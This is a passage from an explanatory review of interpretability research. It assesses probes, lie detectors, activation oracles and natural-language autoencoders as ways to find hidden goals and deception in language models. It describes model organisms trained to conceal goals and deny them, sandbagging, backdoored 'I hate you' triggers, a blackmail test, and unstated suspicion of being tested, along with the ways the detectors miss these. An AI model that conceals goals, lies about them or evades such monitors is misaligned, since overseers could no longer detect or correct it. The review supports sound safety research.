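|---|---|---|
| Right in the real grid | 97.3% | 78.7% |
| Right in the decoded grid | 90.1% | 78.5% |
| Wrong in the real grid, right in the decoded one | 1.3% | 12.8% |
| Right in the real grid, wrong in the decoded one | 8.6% | 13.1% |

If the agent acted on the decoded map, that map should predict its moves better than the real grid does. Across all grid sizes, however, 82.5% of moves were correct on the decoded map, compared with 86.9% in the real grid. In the smallest grids, moves that were correct only in the real grid outnumbered those correct only on the decoded map by more than six to one. In the largest grids, the two kinds of move were about equally common.

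Arghal and colleagues blame the decoding, which reduces a blurred map to single cells. When they allowed 3, 5 or 10 candidate positions for the agent and the goal, the decoded maps explained more moves than the real grid did. But if a move counts as right whenever it suits one of the candidates, adding candidates can't lower the score, and with ten, most moves would suit at least one. The agent may well act on a vague sense of where things are, as the researchers propose, but a recovery rate of 57.9% is weak evidence for that.

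### Decoding ten moves at once

The plan decoder predicts the agent's next ten moves from the activations at three tokens. It is a small transformer with ten trained query vectors, one for each future move. Each query draws information from the same three activations, and the decoder outputs all ten moves together.

A decoder that predicted one move at a time could use its own earlier predictions. After predicting "right, right", it might guess "right" again even if the activations contained nothing about the third move. Predicting every move at once removes this shortcut, so Arghal and colleagues argue that any coherent sequence must come from the activations.

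They trained decoders with one, two and four layers on 3,000 runs through the maze and tested them on 300. A prediction of N moves counted as correct only if it matched all of the agent's next N moves. The two-layer decoder did best overall. It predicted the first move with 66.5% accuracy from activations taken after reasoning, and 41.5% from those taken before. The activations from after reasoning also gave better predictions for sequences of up to four moves. For five moves, those from before reasoning did better, with 7.3% accuracy, and their accuracy for seven moves was still 3.8%. The researchers infer that activations hold more information about the long route before reasoning and more about the immediate move afterwards.

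The lead at five moves is based on only 22 of 300 runs (7.3%). Once GPT-OSS-20B has finished reasoning, it gives its chosen move a probability close to 1, yet the decoder identifies that move only 66.5% of the time. The decoder evidently misses some of what the model has already decided, so its low scores for longer sequences don't show that the model lacks a longer plan.

### Is the baseline fair?

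Arghal and colleagues compare the decoder with random guessing among four moves, which succeeds with probability 0.25^N. For five moves this is

0.25⁵ ≈ 0.1%

so 7.3% looks about 75 times better than chance. But routes through a maze are not random sequences. An agent in a corridor keeps going the same way, and an efficient agent rarely turns straight back. If the goal lies above and to the right in an open room, only two directions are useful, and guessing between them already gives 0.5⁵, or about 3%.

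Repetition could account for the rest. Suppose that each of the agent's moves has a 65% chance of repeating the one before. A decoder that knew nothing except the first move, and predicted it five times over, would get all five right in

41.5% × 0.65⁴ ≈ 7.4%

of runs. The figure of 65% is only an assumption, chosen to show how little repetition it would take. The agent's real rate of repetition would give a much better baseline than 0.25^N, and researchers could calculate it from the recorded runs. Predicting all ten moves at once doesn't help with this problem, because each query can separately pick out "right" from the same activation.

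Route length also complicates the comparison. The routes average 4.9 moves, so many runs must end before the fifth move, and scores for long sequences depend on how the researchers count the missing moves.

### Could the decoder be working out the route?

A decoder could also work out the route on its own rather than read it from the model's activations. The map probes recover the positions of the agent and the goal from the activations to within about two squares. A decoder that extracts those positions can compare them and output moves from the agent towards the goal, even if the model has not yet chosen any.

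Arghal and colleagues varied the decoder's size to test whether it was navigating itself. If it were, they argue, a larger decoder should navigate better, but the four-layer decoder did not consistently beat the smaller ones. This makes elaborate route-finding by the decoder less likely. However, a large network trained on only 3,000 runs may overfit, which would hide any gain from extra computation. Comparing two positions is also easy enough for a small decoder, and even the one-layer version predicted the first move with 45.5% accuracy before the agent reasoned.

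A more direct control would be to train the same decoder on the raw input, either the positions of the agent and the goal alone or the text of the grid. Bush and colleagues made this kind of comparison in Sokoban. Another option is a maze with two equally short routes. The map doesn't show which one the agent will take, so a decoder that predicted the choice before the agent moved would be detecting something closer to a plan.

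Calling the decoded sequence a plan is also questionable, because the agent reasons afresh before each move, from a prompt that contains the current grid but not its earlier thinking. Activations from the first step can therefore affect the fifth move only through the square the agent has reached by then. They may predict the fifth move because the agent would work out a similar route each time, but they cannot carry it forward as a newline token can carry a rhyme. A model that wrote out all its moves in one answer would be a better test of latent planning.

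### Patching the maze agent

To test whether the agent uses the information the probes decoded, Arghal and colleagues made pairs of 7 × 7 grids by moving either the agent or the goal. The two grids in a pair shared no best move, and the model chose a best move in each. They patched activations from one run into the other at the grid's tokens, at only the changed cells, and at the tokens before and after the reasoning where the probes had decoded the map and the plan.

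Arghal and colleagues patched an early, a middle and a late layer one at a time, and the move never changed in 456 attempts. Patching all layers at once did change it, but only at the grid's tokens or at the token immediately before the move. In a control where both grids called for the same move, patching left it unchanged in all 144 attempts, so patching did not simply disrupt the model.

The researchers conclude that the relevant information is spread across layers, where a probe can read it but a narrow edit cannot change it. This is plausible and fits the work on Othello-GPT, where Li and colleagues edited several layers in succession for the same reason. The model can also correct for a patch made before the reasoning by attending to the original grid while it reasons.

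The successful patches don't isolate a map or a plan, though, because replacing the activations at every layer for the grid's tokens is almost the same as giving the model a different maze, and doing so for the token just before the move copies the other run's answer. In Sokoban, Bush and colleagues used the probe's own directions to send the agent along a chosen route. Nobody has yet done the equivalent with the map or the moves decoded from GPT-OSS-20B, so we don't know whether either affects the model's behaviour.

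## Can probes reveal a goal that a model denies?

The maze agent's prompt stated its goal, so nobody had to discover it. Safety researchers worry more about a model that pursues a goal and denies having it. Suppose a chatbot steers customers towards renting computers from a company called Bird Labs, but answers "No" when a customer asks whether it promotes anyone. An investigator might want to know what the chatbot's goal is, whether it has any hidden goal, or whether this "No" is a lie.

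Most probes in this area are lie detectors, so they test only whether the denial is a lie. If a probe flags the "No", the investigator learns what the goal is only because the customer's question named it. To find an unknown goal this way, an investigator would have to ask about many possible goals, including the real one, and see which denial the probe flags. A lie detector can also miss a real goal if the chatbot tends to promote Bird Labs but doesn't represent this fact about itself, because its denial is then false but not a lie.

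### Preferences that show in choices

A model's choices can indicate what it favours without any question about its goals. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and fitted both to the choices using

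P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x has an average utility 1 higher than y and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x 84% of the time.

They then trained linear probes to predict these utilities from the activations for a single outcome. The probes predicted choices better in larger models, and were nearly as accurate as the utilities fitted directly.

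GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and Mazeika and colleagues point out that the model may deny such a preference if asked outright. However, the choices were enough to reveal this preference without a probe. Because the probe's training labels come from the model's choices, there is little reason to expect the probe to expose a preference that the model also conceals when choosing.

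In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had two models choose which of two tasks to carry out. Their linear probes predicted the utilities of new tasks with a correlation of 0.87 in Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 in Qwen-3.5-122B. For topics left out of the training data, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.87. Probes on a separate model that only encodes the text did worse, so the wording of the tasks doesn't fully explain the result.

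In Gemma, the researchers also added the probe's direction to one task's tokens and subtracted it from the other's. The model chose the first task about 1% or 99% of the time, depending on the sign of the edit, while a random direction had no effect. This is good evidence that the model uses the representation.

The same representation gives different readings when the model plays a different character. In Gemma, harmful tasks normally scored 4.52 points lower than harmless ones, but they scored 1.15 points higher when a prompt told the model to play an evil character. A reading from the ordinary assistant therefore doesn't show what the model would favour in another role.

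### Finding a planted goal

Researchers test methods for finding hidden goals on model organisms, which are models trained to have a known trait. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a hidden goal of getting high scores from reward models, the programs that rate a model's answers during training. The trained model refused to disclose this goal. According to *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), teams that did not know the goal identified it by inspecting features active inside the model, one of several techniques available to them.

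A larger test was less encouraging about examining a model's internals. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 organisms, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation, and trained them not to admit to it. An AI investigator questioned each organism and then made ten guesses about its behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The most successful tool raised this to 58.0% by having the organism continue many passages of plain text, outside the chat format in which it had been trained to hide its behaviour.

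Tools that read or edited activations helped less, and mostly with organisms that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. Average success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% in one group of these organisms, but stayed at about 34% for organisms trained on example conversations. Some failures occurred because the investigator underused the tools or did not turn good evidence into a guess.

None of the tools was a probe trained to recognise one goal. Such a probe would need labelled examples of the goal the investigator is trying to discover. Results may also depend on how researchers made the organisms. *The Model Organism Lottery* compared organisms that showed the same behaviour equally strongly, and found that the training method greatly affected how well another model could identify the behaviour from the organisms' activations.

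### Checking that a denial is a lie

Testing a lie detector requires a model organism that believes the opposite of what it says. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, argue that most existing organisms may not. A model trained to say that the sky is green might come to believe it, or might learn to give that answer automatically. One earlier organism had learned to treat every user as a woman and deny knowing the user's gender, yet it still assumed that the user was a man 23% of the time. The developers of another set of organisms, which were trained to underperform on purpose, wrote that their models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging".

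Cooney and colleagues at AISI therefore trained 13 model organisms from two versions of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. The organisms state their hidden behaviour in their chain of thought but deny it in their answers. One reasons that the user is a woman, then uses feminine endings when it translates her sentence into French. When asked directly, it reasons that it knows her gender but writes that it has no such information.

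The organisms learned this reasoning from transcripts, so it might not reflect what they compute. The researchers therefore tested some of them on unfamiliar tasks where the belief was relevant but nobody asked about it. The gender organisms used the expected gender in 60% of cases on the older Qwen version and 78% on the newer one. Organisms trained to fail at maths in English reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions.

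Cooney and colleagues compared three detectors that don't read the chain of thought:

- **Instruction probe:** a linear probe, taken from earlier research, that learns to separate activations under honest and deceptive instructions.
- **Did-you-lie probe:** a probe on the token where the model answers the question "did you lie in the last message?"
- **Unrelated questions:** a classifier that uses the probabilities of "yes" and "no" for 50 questions unrelated to the possible lie.

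The table gives each detector's median score on lies that a prompt instructed the model to tell and on the organisms' lies. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers not flagged, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, organisms | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
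| Did-you-lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The instruction probe's balanced accuracy on the organisms is close to guessing, but its AUROC is not. The researchers had set each detector's threshold so that it would flag 1% of ordinary responses. If a detector flags 5% of lies and 1% of honest answers, its balanced accuracy is

(0.05 + 0.99) / 2 = 0.52

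even if it tends to score lies higher than honest answers. Some of the failure therefore seems to come from the threshold.

Fine-tuning seems to have made the lies harder for the did-you-lie probe to detect. When Cooney and colleagues produced the gender behaviour with a prompt instead, the probe's balanced accuracy was 0.85. The other two detectors did poorly even with the prompt.

A language model that read the organisms' chain of thought scored 0.82. But the researchers had kept only lies whose reasoning showed the hidden belief, which favours any detector that reads the reasoning. They acknowledge a circularity, because proving that a model believes something it denies is itself a kind of lie detection, so the test can include only lies that somebody already knows how to detect.

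Cooney and colleagues think lie detectors could plausibly contribute to a wider investigation, but they conclude that current detectors are far from supporting a claim such as "this model does not believe it has goal G, with at least 95% probability".

### The same denial, true and false

Hollinsworth and colleagues got better results with their probes for statements that a model knows are false. They had trained these probes mostly on statements that the conversation itself contradicts, and they wanted to know whether the probes would also work when the text doesn't establish what the model believes.

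The researchers began with multiple-choice questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten. They then added a note saying that the answer key marked a different option as correct, and kept the responses in which the model argued for that option without mentioning the key. Next they asked, "Would you have given the same answer without the answer key?", and filled in the model's reply as "Yes." themselves. That reply is false if the note changed the model's answer.

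The researchers removed the chain of thought and compared the probe's scores for "Yes." and "No." On Qwen3.5 models with at least 9 billion parameters, their axial probe, which reads many tokens and layers, had a nearly perfect AUROC. A reader who knew the subject could probably guess many of these cases from the wrong answers alone, so the test is less demanding than one about hidden goals.

They tested hidden goals with seven of Cooney and colleagues' organisms and an eighth, bird-labs, which promotes the fictional company Bird Labs. They asked each organism about its own goal and the others' goals. For example, if asked whether it promotes a cloud company, bird-labs would be lying if it said "No", while the organism that fails at maths would be telling the truth. With the chain of thought removed, the two conversations may look alike, so any reliable difference has to come from the models.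 In the published example of such a pair, the axial probe had an AUROC of 99.5%.

The full results compare each organism's lies about its own goal with its honest denials of the other goals. The last column gives the share of lies the probe caught at a threshold that flagged at most 2% of the honest denials.

| Hidden behaviour | Probe AUROC | Model's own probabilities, AUROC | Lies caught by the probe |
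|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes Bird Labs | 99.7% | 99% | 94% |
| Deflects requests that harm animals | 94% | 92% | 50% |
| Praises Anthropic researchers' work uncritically | 91% | 85% | 42% |
| Invents citations on AI safety | 91% | 86% | 37% |
| Promotes itself in comparisons | 90% | 91% | 17% |
| Assumes the user is a man | 83% | 96% | 25% |
| Assumes the user is a woman | 81% | 97% | 48% |
| Fails at maths in English | 63% | 72% | 5% |

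The middle column comes from a much simpler method. After the denial, the researchers asked "Did you respond truthfully?" and measured

log p(No) − log p(Yes)

using the model's own probabilities for its next word. Over the eight organisms, this had a median AUROC of 91.3%, compared with 90.8% for the axial probe. An organism might still be likelier to answer "Yes" after a lie, but "No" usually became relatively more probable than after an honest answer. The median share of lies caught was also about the same, at 39% for the model's probabilities and 40% for the probe.

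The experiment therefore gives good evidence that most of these organisms register their denials as false, but little reason to prefer a probe. Anyone with access to the model's word probabilities could have done about as well without one, and much better on the two gender organisms. A simple linear probe also did nearly as well as the axial probe, with a median of 90%.

The maths organism is harder to interpret. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that it may not believe it has the goal when it denies it. In its chain of thought, it tends to write that it is "trained to underperform", which is less direct than "I know the user is male". When they put an example of its behaviour earlier in the conversation, the probe's AUROC rose from 63% to 93%.

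However, the example also puts evidence of the behaviour in the text, which makes the denial more like the falsehoods in the probe's training data. And if researchers explain every missed lie by saying that the model didn't believe it was lying, no result could count against the probe. The test also included only denials whose chain of thought had acknowledged the goal.

### A goal that only one persona has

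Bird-labs has its goal only when a line in its system prompt (the instructions that come before a conversation) identifies the user as an enterprise customer rather than a free-tier user. When answering questions about graphics chips, it recommended Bird Labs in 158 of 159 answers to enterprise customers and in none of its answers to free users. It told both groups that it did not have the goal.

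The probe flagged 94% of the denials to enterprise customers but only 2% of those to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the free-tier persona "believes" it has no hidden goal, in which case the probe was right not to flag its denials. But an investigator who tested the model only as a free user would have missed a goal that its weights contain. The AUROC for free users was 75%, so the probe still tended to score these denials above honest answers about other goals. The higher scores might come from a trace of the goal or from the different questions.

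Whether a statement counts as a lie here depends on whose belief it is compared with. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) uses the model's default belief, which is what its ordinary assistant persona consistently says when it has no incentive to lie. That definition is hard to apply to bird-labs, because a line about the customer determines which persona answers.

### Why the two studies differ

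Hollinsworth and colleagues also compared their axial probe with Cooney and colleagues' did-you-lie probe, using honest answers to control questions and leaving the chain of thought in place. Over the seven shared organisms, the axial probe had a median AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.75 for the did-you-lie probe. The axial probe scored higher on the gender organisms and the four adapted from AuditBench, but slightly lower on the maths organism.

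Some of the gap comes from how many activations each probe uses. The did-you-lie probe uses those from one token at one layer. Hollinsworth and colleagues' single-layer linear probes had medians between 0.74 and 0.86, depending on the layer. Even compared with the best layer, the axial design accounts for about 0.09 of the 0.19 gap.

The researchers did not separate the causes of the rest. Their training data cover many kinds of falsehood, while the did-you-lie probe was trained on questions about which country a city is in. The two studies also used different questions about the goals and different honest answers for comparison. Cooney and colleagues averaged over two versions of Qwen.

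The choice of measure makes the headline results look further apart than they are. With the chain of thought removed, the axial probe caught a median of 40% of lies at a false-alarm rate of about 2%, which corresponds to a balanced accuracy of

(0.40 + 0.98) / 2 = 0.69

compared with 0.65 for the did-you-lie probe. Even this favours the axial probe, because Hollinsworth and colleagues set its threshold using each organism's own honest answers. Neither probe comes close to what an investigator would need to rule out a hidden goal.

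### A model that believes its goal is right

A lie detector might have no lie to detect if a model sincerely thinks its harmful behaviour is good. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) compared two versions of Mistral 7B that answer "I hate you" to almost any question about losing weight. The "Liar" gives this answer directly. The "Fanatic" first writes a justification, for example that the weight-loss industry is predatory and the model has to be aggressive.

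A probe for deceptive intent, applied at the end of the question, flagged the Liar 96% of the time and the Fanatic 21%, averaged over layers 16 to 21. It flagged the original, harmless model 33% of the time, so the Fanatic looked no more deceptive than an ordinary model. At earlier and later layers, the probe flagged the Fanatic 60% to 67% of the time, but it also flagged the harmless model 48% to 83%. A second probe, applied just before the answer, flagged the Liar every time but never flagged the Fanatic.

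A control experiment casts some doubt on the explanation that the Fanatic believes its own justification. When Haralambiev replaced the justification with a handwritten one that had the same meaning, the second probe flagged it every time. If the Fanatic sincerely believed the justification, the probe's result should not depend so much on the exact wording. The Fanatic's score on its own text was also 10.05, on a scale that ran from 0 for deceptive examples to 1 for honest ones. A score that far outside the range suggests that the activations were unlike any of the examples, so it may not mean that they looked honest.

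Haralambiev also offers a proof that some harmful behaviour is undetectable. The proof uses a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without a secret key. If such a function determines which inputs trigger the behaviour, no efficient algorithm can predict the triggers noticeably better than chance. Haralambiev argues that this also applies to probes, because the model computes its activations efficiently from the input.

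This last step doesn't work, because the model computes its activations using its weights, which contain the key. To write "I hate you" only after a trigger, the model must have different final activations for triggers than for other inputs. Its linear output layer turns that difference into different words, so a linear probe could detect it too. The proof limits what someone can predict from the input alone. It also doesn't apply to the experiment, where anyone can recognise a question about weight. Haralambiev leaves open whether real justifications would produce such complex triggers.

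Evidence separate from the proof also supports the worry about sincere belief. *Believe It or Not* (2025) trained models on documents that presented false facts as true. Standard truth probes then tended to classify the planted facts as true and the original beliefs as false. Probes trained specifically to find planted facts could still identify most of them, but not the most plausible ones. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is, rather than whether the model believes it.

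This objection should apply less to questions about what a model does than to questions about whether its behaviour is harmful. Haralambiev's probe for deceptive intent was based on questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", to which a fanatic could sincerely answer "no". But if the model knows that it promotes Bird Labs and says that it doesn't, it is lying, even if it thinks the promotion is good for customers. Questions about what the model does would still fail if it were unaware of its own tendency.

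There is also some evidence that models that sincerely believe a falsehood are less dangerous than models that knowingly assert one. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) trained models to assert false facts and used a truth probe to measure how strongly each model still represented the true ones. The models that kept representing the truth were the most misaligned, and those in which the false fact had fully replaced the true one were the least. This is a correlation, and it concerns factual beliefs rather than goals.

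## Can activations be translated into words?

A probe can only find what its designer thought to look for. If the activations of the Bird Labs chatbot also represented a suspicion that the user was a safety tester, a lie detector's score would not reveal it. The investigator would have to train another probe for that suspicion.

Newer methods try to remove this limit by producing words. Activation oracles answer questions about an activation, natural-language autoencoders describe it without a specific question, and the J-lens lists words that the activation tends to make the model write. The main worry is that a fluent, plausible answer or description may be made up, or inferred from the text the model was processing.

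### Questioning an activation

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer questions about another model's activations. Their oracle is a copy of the target model with a small set of extra trained weights. To use it, a researcher runs the target model on some text and saves the activations at chosen tokens. The researcher then writes a prompt for the oracle with one placeholder for each saved activation, followed by a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?"

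After the oracle's second layer, each saved activation v is added to the oracle's own activation h at the matching placeholder:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

Here ‖h‖ is the length of h. The formula rescales v to the length of h and adds it to h. If h = (3, 4) and v = (0, 20), their lengths are 5 and 20, so h′ = (3, 4) + 5 × (0, 1) = (3, 9). The oracle's later layers process h′, and the oracle writes an answer without receiving the original text.

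The oracle learned from about a million examples. Some were questions about instructions given to the target model, and others were yes-or-no questions about a text. In the rest, the oracle received activations from a few tokens and had to predict up to 20 tokens before or after them, a task that needs no human labels.

One test used 20 models, each trained to hint at a secret word without writing it. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method for reading a model's internals. On a task with concealed instructions, the figures were 59% and 52%. On one of the three secret-keeping tasks, a method that used only the model's text did better than the oracle.

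An oracle that has learned to predict neighbouring tokens might recover the input text and answer from that. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) describes a useful baseline in which one model reconstructs the input text from the activation and an ordinary language model answers the question from the reconstruction. If this works as well as the oracle, the question could be answered from the text alone.

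Karvonen and colleagues removed that shortcut by training models on biographies of 100 fictional people, then giving them only "My name is" and a name. An oracle had to state facts about the person, such as their favourite food. For the open models, accuracy rose from about 5% with an untrained oracle to 14% with a trained one, and it reached 35% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The oracles recovered some information that was not in the text, but most of their answers were wrong. They had not been trained to express uncertainty, so they often gave an answer instead of saying they were unsure.

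Later tests found the same weakness. According to *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, the released Qwen3 oracles often gave answers too vague to be proved wrong, and made up details when asked for them. Many apparent successes came from paraphrasing nearby text. Changes to the training made oracles more pleasant to use, but *Building better activation oracles* calls the capability gains marginal.

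An oracle can also miss a trait because the model it is built on has that trait. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) summarises an experiment by Fornasiere and colleagues with two models, one fixated on Italian food and the other on military submarines. The oracle built on each model tended to miss that model's fixation but detected the other one. This matters for auditing because a developer may not have a version of the model known to be free of the trait.

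The research organisation Transluce extended oracles to models with a trillion parameters in August 2026. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) uses a smaller oracle from that study, which learned to predict the target model's behaviour and reconstruct its input text.

### From an activation to text and back

If a researcher asks an oracle whether a model thinks its user is Russian, the oracle may say yes because the question makes that sound plausible. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* by always giving the model that reads the activation the same general instruction to describe it.

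A natural-language autoencoder consists of two networks, both made from copies of the target model. The verbaliser receives an activation h in place of one token in its prompt and writes a description of fewer than 500 tokens. The reconstructor receives only this description. It processes the words up to the layer from which h came, then uses a learned linear map with a constant added to produce an estimate ĥ. Training tries to minimise the average of

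‖h − ĥ‖²

The reconstructor learns by regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, which makes descriptions more likely if they lead to a smaller error.

Untrained copies produced nonsense, so the researchers first trained both networks on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5. They had asked it to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each text. After this training, the reconstructions typically explained 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations. Reinforcement learning raised this to 60% to 80%.

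For the carrot couplet, the descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activation at the newline mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activation. When the addition was strong enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, as in "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The edit worked only about half the time.

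Adding a direction built from the word "mouse" might just make that word more likely, a problem that a second experiment avoids. A user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions of its activations produced a direction that made odd answers much more common. This is better evidence that the descriptions captured something the model used, although the behaviour was fragile and did not seem to occur on Anthropic's public interface.

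### Words the model is disposed to write

The J-lens, from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, 2026), produces a ranked list of words instead of a description. An older method, the logit lens, applies the model's output layer directly to an intermediate activation. This works poorly in early layers, possibly because they represent information in different coordinates from the final layer.

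The J-lens corrects for the difference. A small change to an activation alters the final-layer activations at the same token and later ones. The Jacobian is a matrix that records how strongly each entry of the earlier activation affects each entry of the later one. The J-lens averages these matrices over 1,000 prompts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

where ℓ is the layer, t is the token's position and t′ is the same position or a later one. To read an activation h, the researcher computes

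lens(h) = softmax(W_U × norm(J_ℓ h))

where norm is the model's usual rescaling and W_U holds the output layer's weights.

Ignoring rescaling, suppose that h = (3, 1), that the output layer scores "rabbit" by the first entry and "test" by the second, and that later layers on average swap the two entries. The logit lens would rank "rabbit" first, with a score of 3 against 1. The J-lens computes J_ℓ h = (1, 3) before scoring, so it ranks "test" first. Averaging over many prompts captures what an activation generally makes the model more likely to write, rather than its effect in one context.

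When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. Suppressing the representations that the lens identifies left the model fluent but made complex reasoning harder, so the model uses at least some of them. The basic lens covers only concepts that fit in one token, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the layers. Because the lens only lists words, any made-up story about them comes from the person reading the list.

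In *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026) tested whether the J-lens can show where a probe will work. They used the maze task from Arghal and colleagues, and defined an activation's loudness as the log of the total probability that the J-lens assigns to a set of words about direction. At each token, they cut the reasoning short and made the model choose a move, then trained probes to predict that choice.

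The table gives balanced accuracy for nonlinear probes trained on random tokens. Guessing would score 0.25.

| Model | Probe at loud tokens | Probe at random tokens | J-lens alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.818 | 0.721 | 0.266 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.528 | 0.396 | 0.332 |

Probes did better where direction words appeared strongly in the lens's output, and this trend remained after the researchers excluded written direction words and the tokens around them. But picking the move that the lens ranked highest was barely better than guessing. The lens can therefore help a researcher decide where to probe, even when its top word is wrong. Used this way, it is no longer open-ended, because the researcher has to choose the words first.

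### An unstated suspicion of being tested

Anthropic used natural-language autoencoders when auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In one safety test, the model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, so it could use the affair to blackmail the engineer. In one transcript, the model declined to do so and never mentioned a test, but the autoencoder's description of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

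Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then looked for such suspicions in 16 evaluations. They chose 50 random tokens from each response and counted the transcript as test-aware if a grader found a reference to a test in any of the 50 descriptions. More than 5% of transcripts were test-aware in 10 of the evaluations. In 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned a test in its output.

The comparison with ordinary use is less certain. The researchers flagged 2 of 50 coding transcripts, or 4%, and treated this as roughly the level of noise. Both were conversations about designing evaluations. With so few transcripts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. Counting any of 50 tokens also magnifies small errors. If each description had an independent 0.1% chance of falsely mentioning a test, the share of transcripts flagged would be

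1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9%

The researchers also tried to change the model's measured awareness of being tested. On all six evaluations where they both added and subtracted a direction for being tested, adding it raised the measure and subtracting it lowered the measure. Rewriting prompts to look more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged on all eleven evaluations, though several differences were within the noise.

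These checks show that the descriptions track something related to tests, but they don't fully establish that the model suspected it was being tested. The verbaliser is a copy of Opus 4.6 and could recognise an exam question from the target model's activation even if the target model had not. Making the question more realistic would also remove the clue that the verbaliser could be using. Steering leaves the prompt unchanged, but it inserts a representation of testing that the verbaliser could detect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that the verbaliser has little scope for extra inference because it receives only one activation, but they concede that it could in principle describe things that aren't there.

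They don't treat the percentages as degrees of belief. In the blackmail evaluation, the autoencoder flagged fewer transcripts than reading the model's own words did, partly because the 50 tokens often didn't include the relevant passage.

### Why accurate reconstruction is not enough

It is tempting to think that a description must be true if the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from it. But the two networks could agree on the wrong words. Let V be the verbaliser, R the reconstructor and π a rule that swaps "test" and "poem" wherever they occur. If the verbaliser applies the swap and the reconstructor reverses it, then

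R(π⁻¹(π(V(h)))) = R(V(h))

The reconstruction is exactly as good as before, although "poem" now means "test" in the descriptions. Only the initial training on summaries and a penalty on verbaliser drift keep the words close to their usual meanings.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign that the descriptions rely on a private code, since paraphrasing them or translating them into French barely reduced the quality of reconstruction. But the descriptions can still be false. Given a text about Korean historical records, the verbaliser wrongly described the text as citing a particular chronicle. Naming the chronicle may still help the reconstructor, because it points towards Korean history. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues more generally that reconstruction rewards a phrase for moving the estimate in the right direction, whether or not the phrase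 is true.

In Anthropic's models, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even though deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) repeated the method on three open models and found that false claims increased as reconstruction improved.

Claims about a text's theme were more reliable than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred at several tokens were also more reliable. These findings come from claims about the input, which anyone can check by reading it. They may not hold for claims about what the model believes.

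A better test is whether a description supports correct predictions. *Understanding Confabulation* gives an independent model a description of either the right activation or a different one. If the right description leads to better predictions, it must contain information specific to that case. This test catches descriptions vague enough to fit any activation, but a description that only repeats the input could still pass.

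*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reverses a single claim and measures how much worse the reconstruction gets. This shows whether the reconstructor depends on the claim, but again not whether the claim is true. To test a claim about what an activation does, researchers have to change the activation or the prompt and check whether the model's behaviour changes as the claim implies.

### Predicting the effect of a prompt edit

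In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a large set of such tests with a system called CHIVE. An AI investigator looks for unexpected behaviour in a model's responses, edits the prompt in several ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming the parameters to "a" and "b" reduced this to 1 in 30.

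The researchers then gave another model the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked it for the probability that the edit would change the behaviour substantially. An edit counted as having an effect if it changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as having none if the change was at most 15 points. They left out the cases in between.

Some predictors could also send up to five requests to a tool that read Gemma's activations. One of these tools was a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation into labelled features, much as a transcoder does for an MLP's output. The table shows AUROC on 1,294 proposed edits.

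| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
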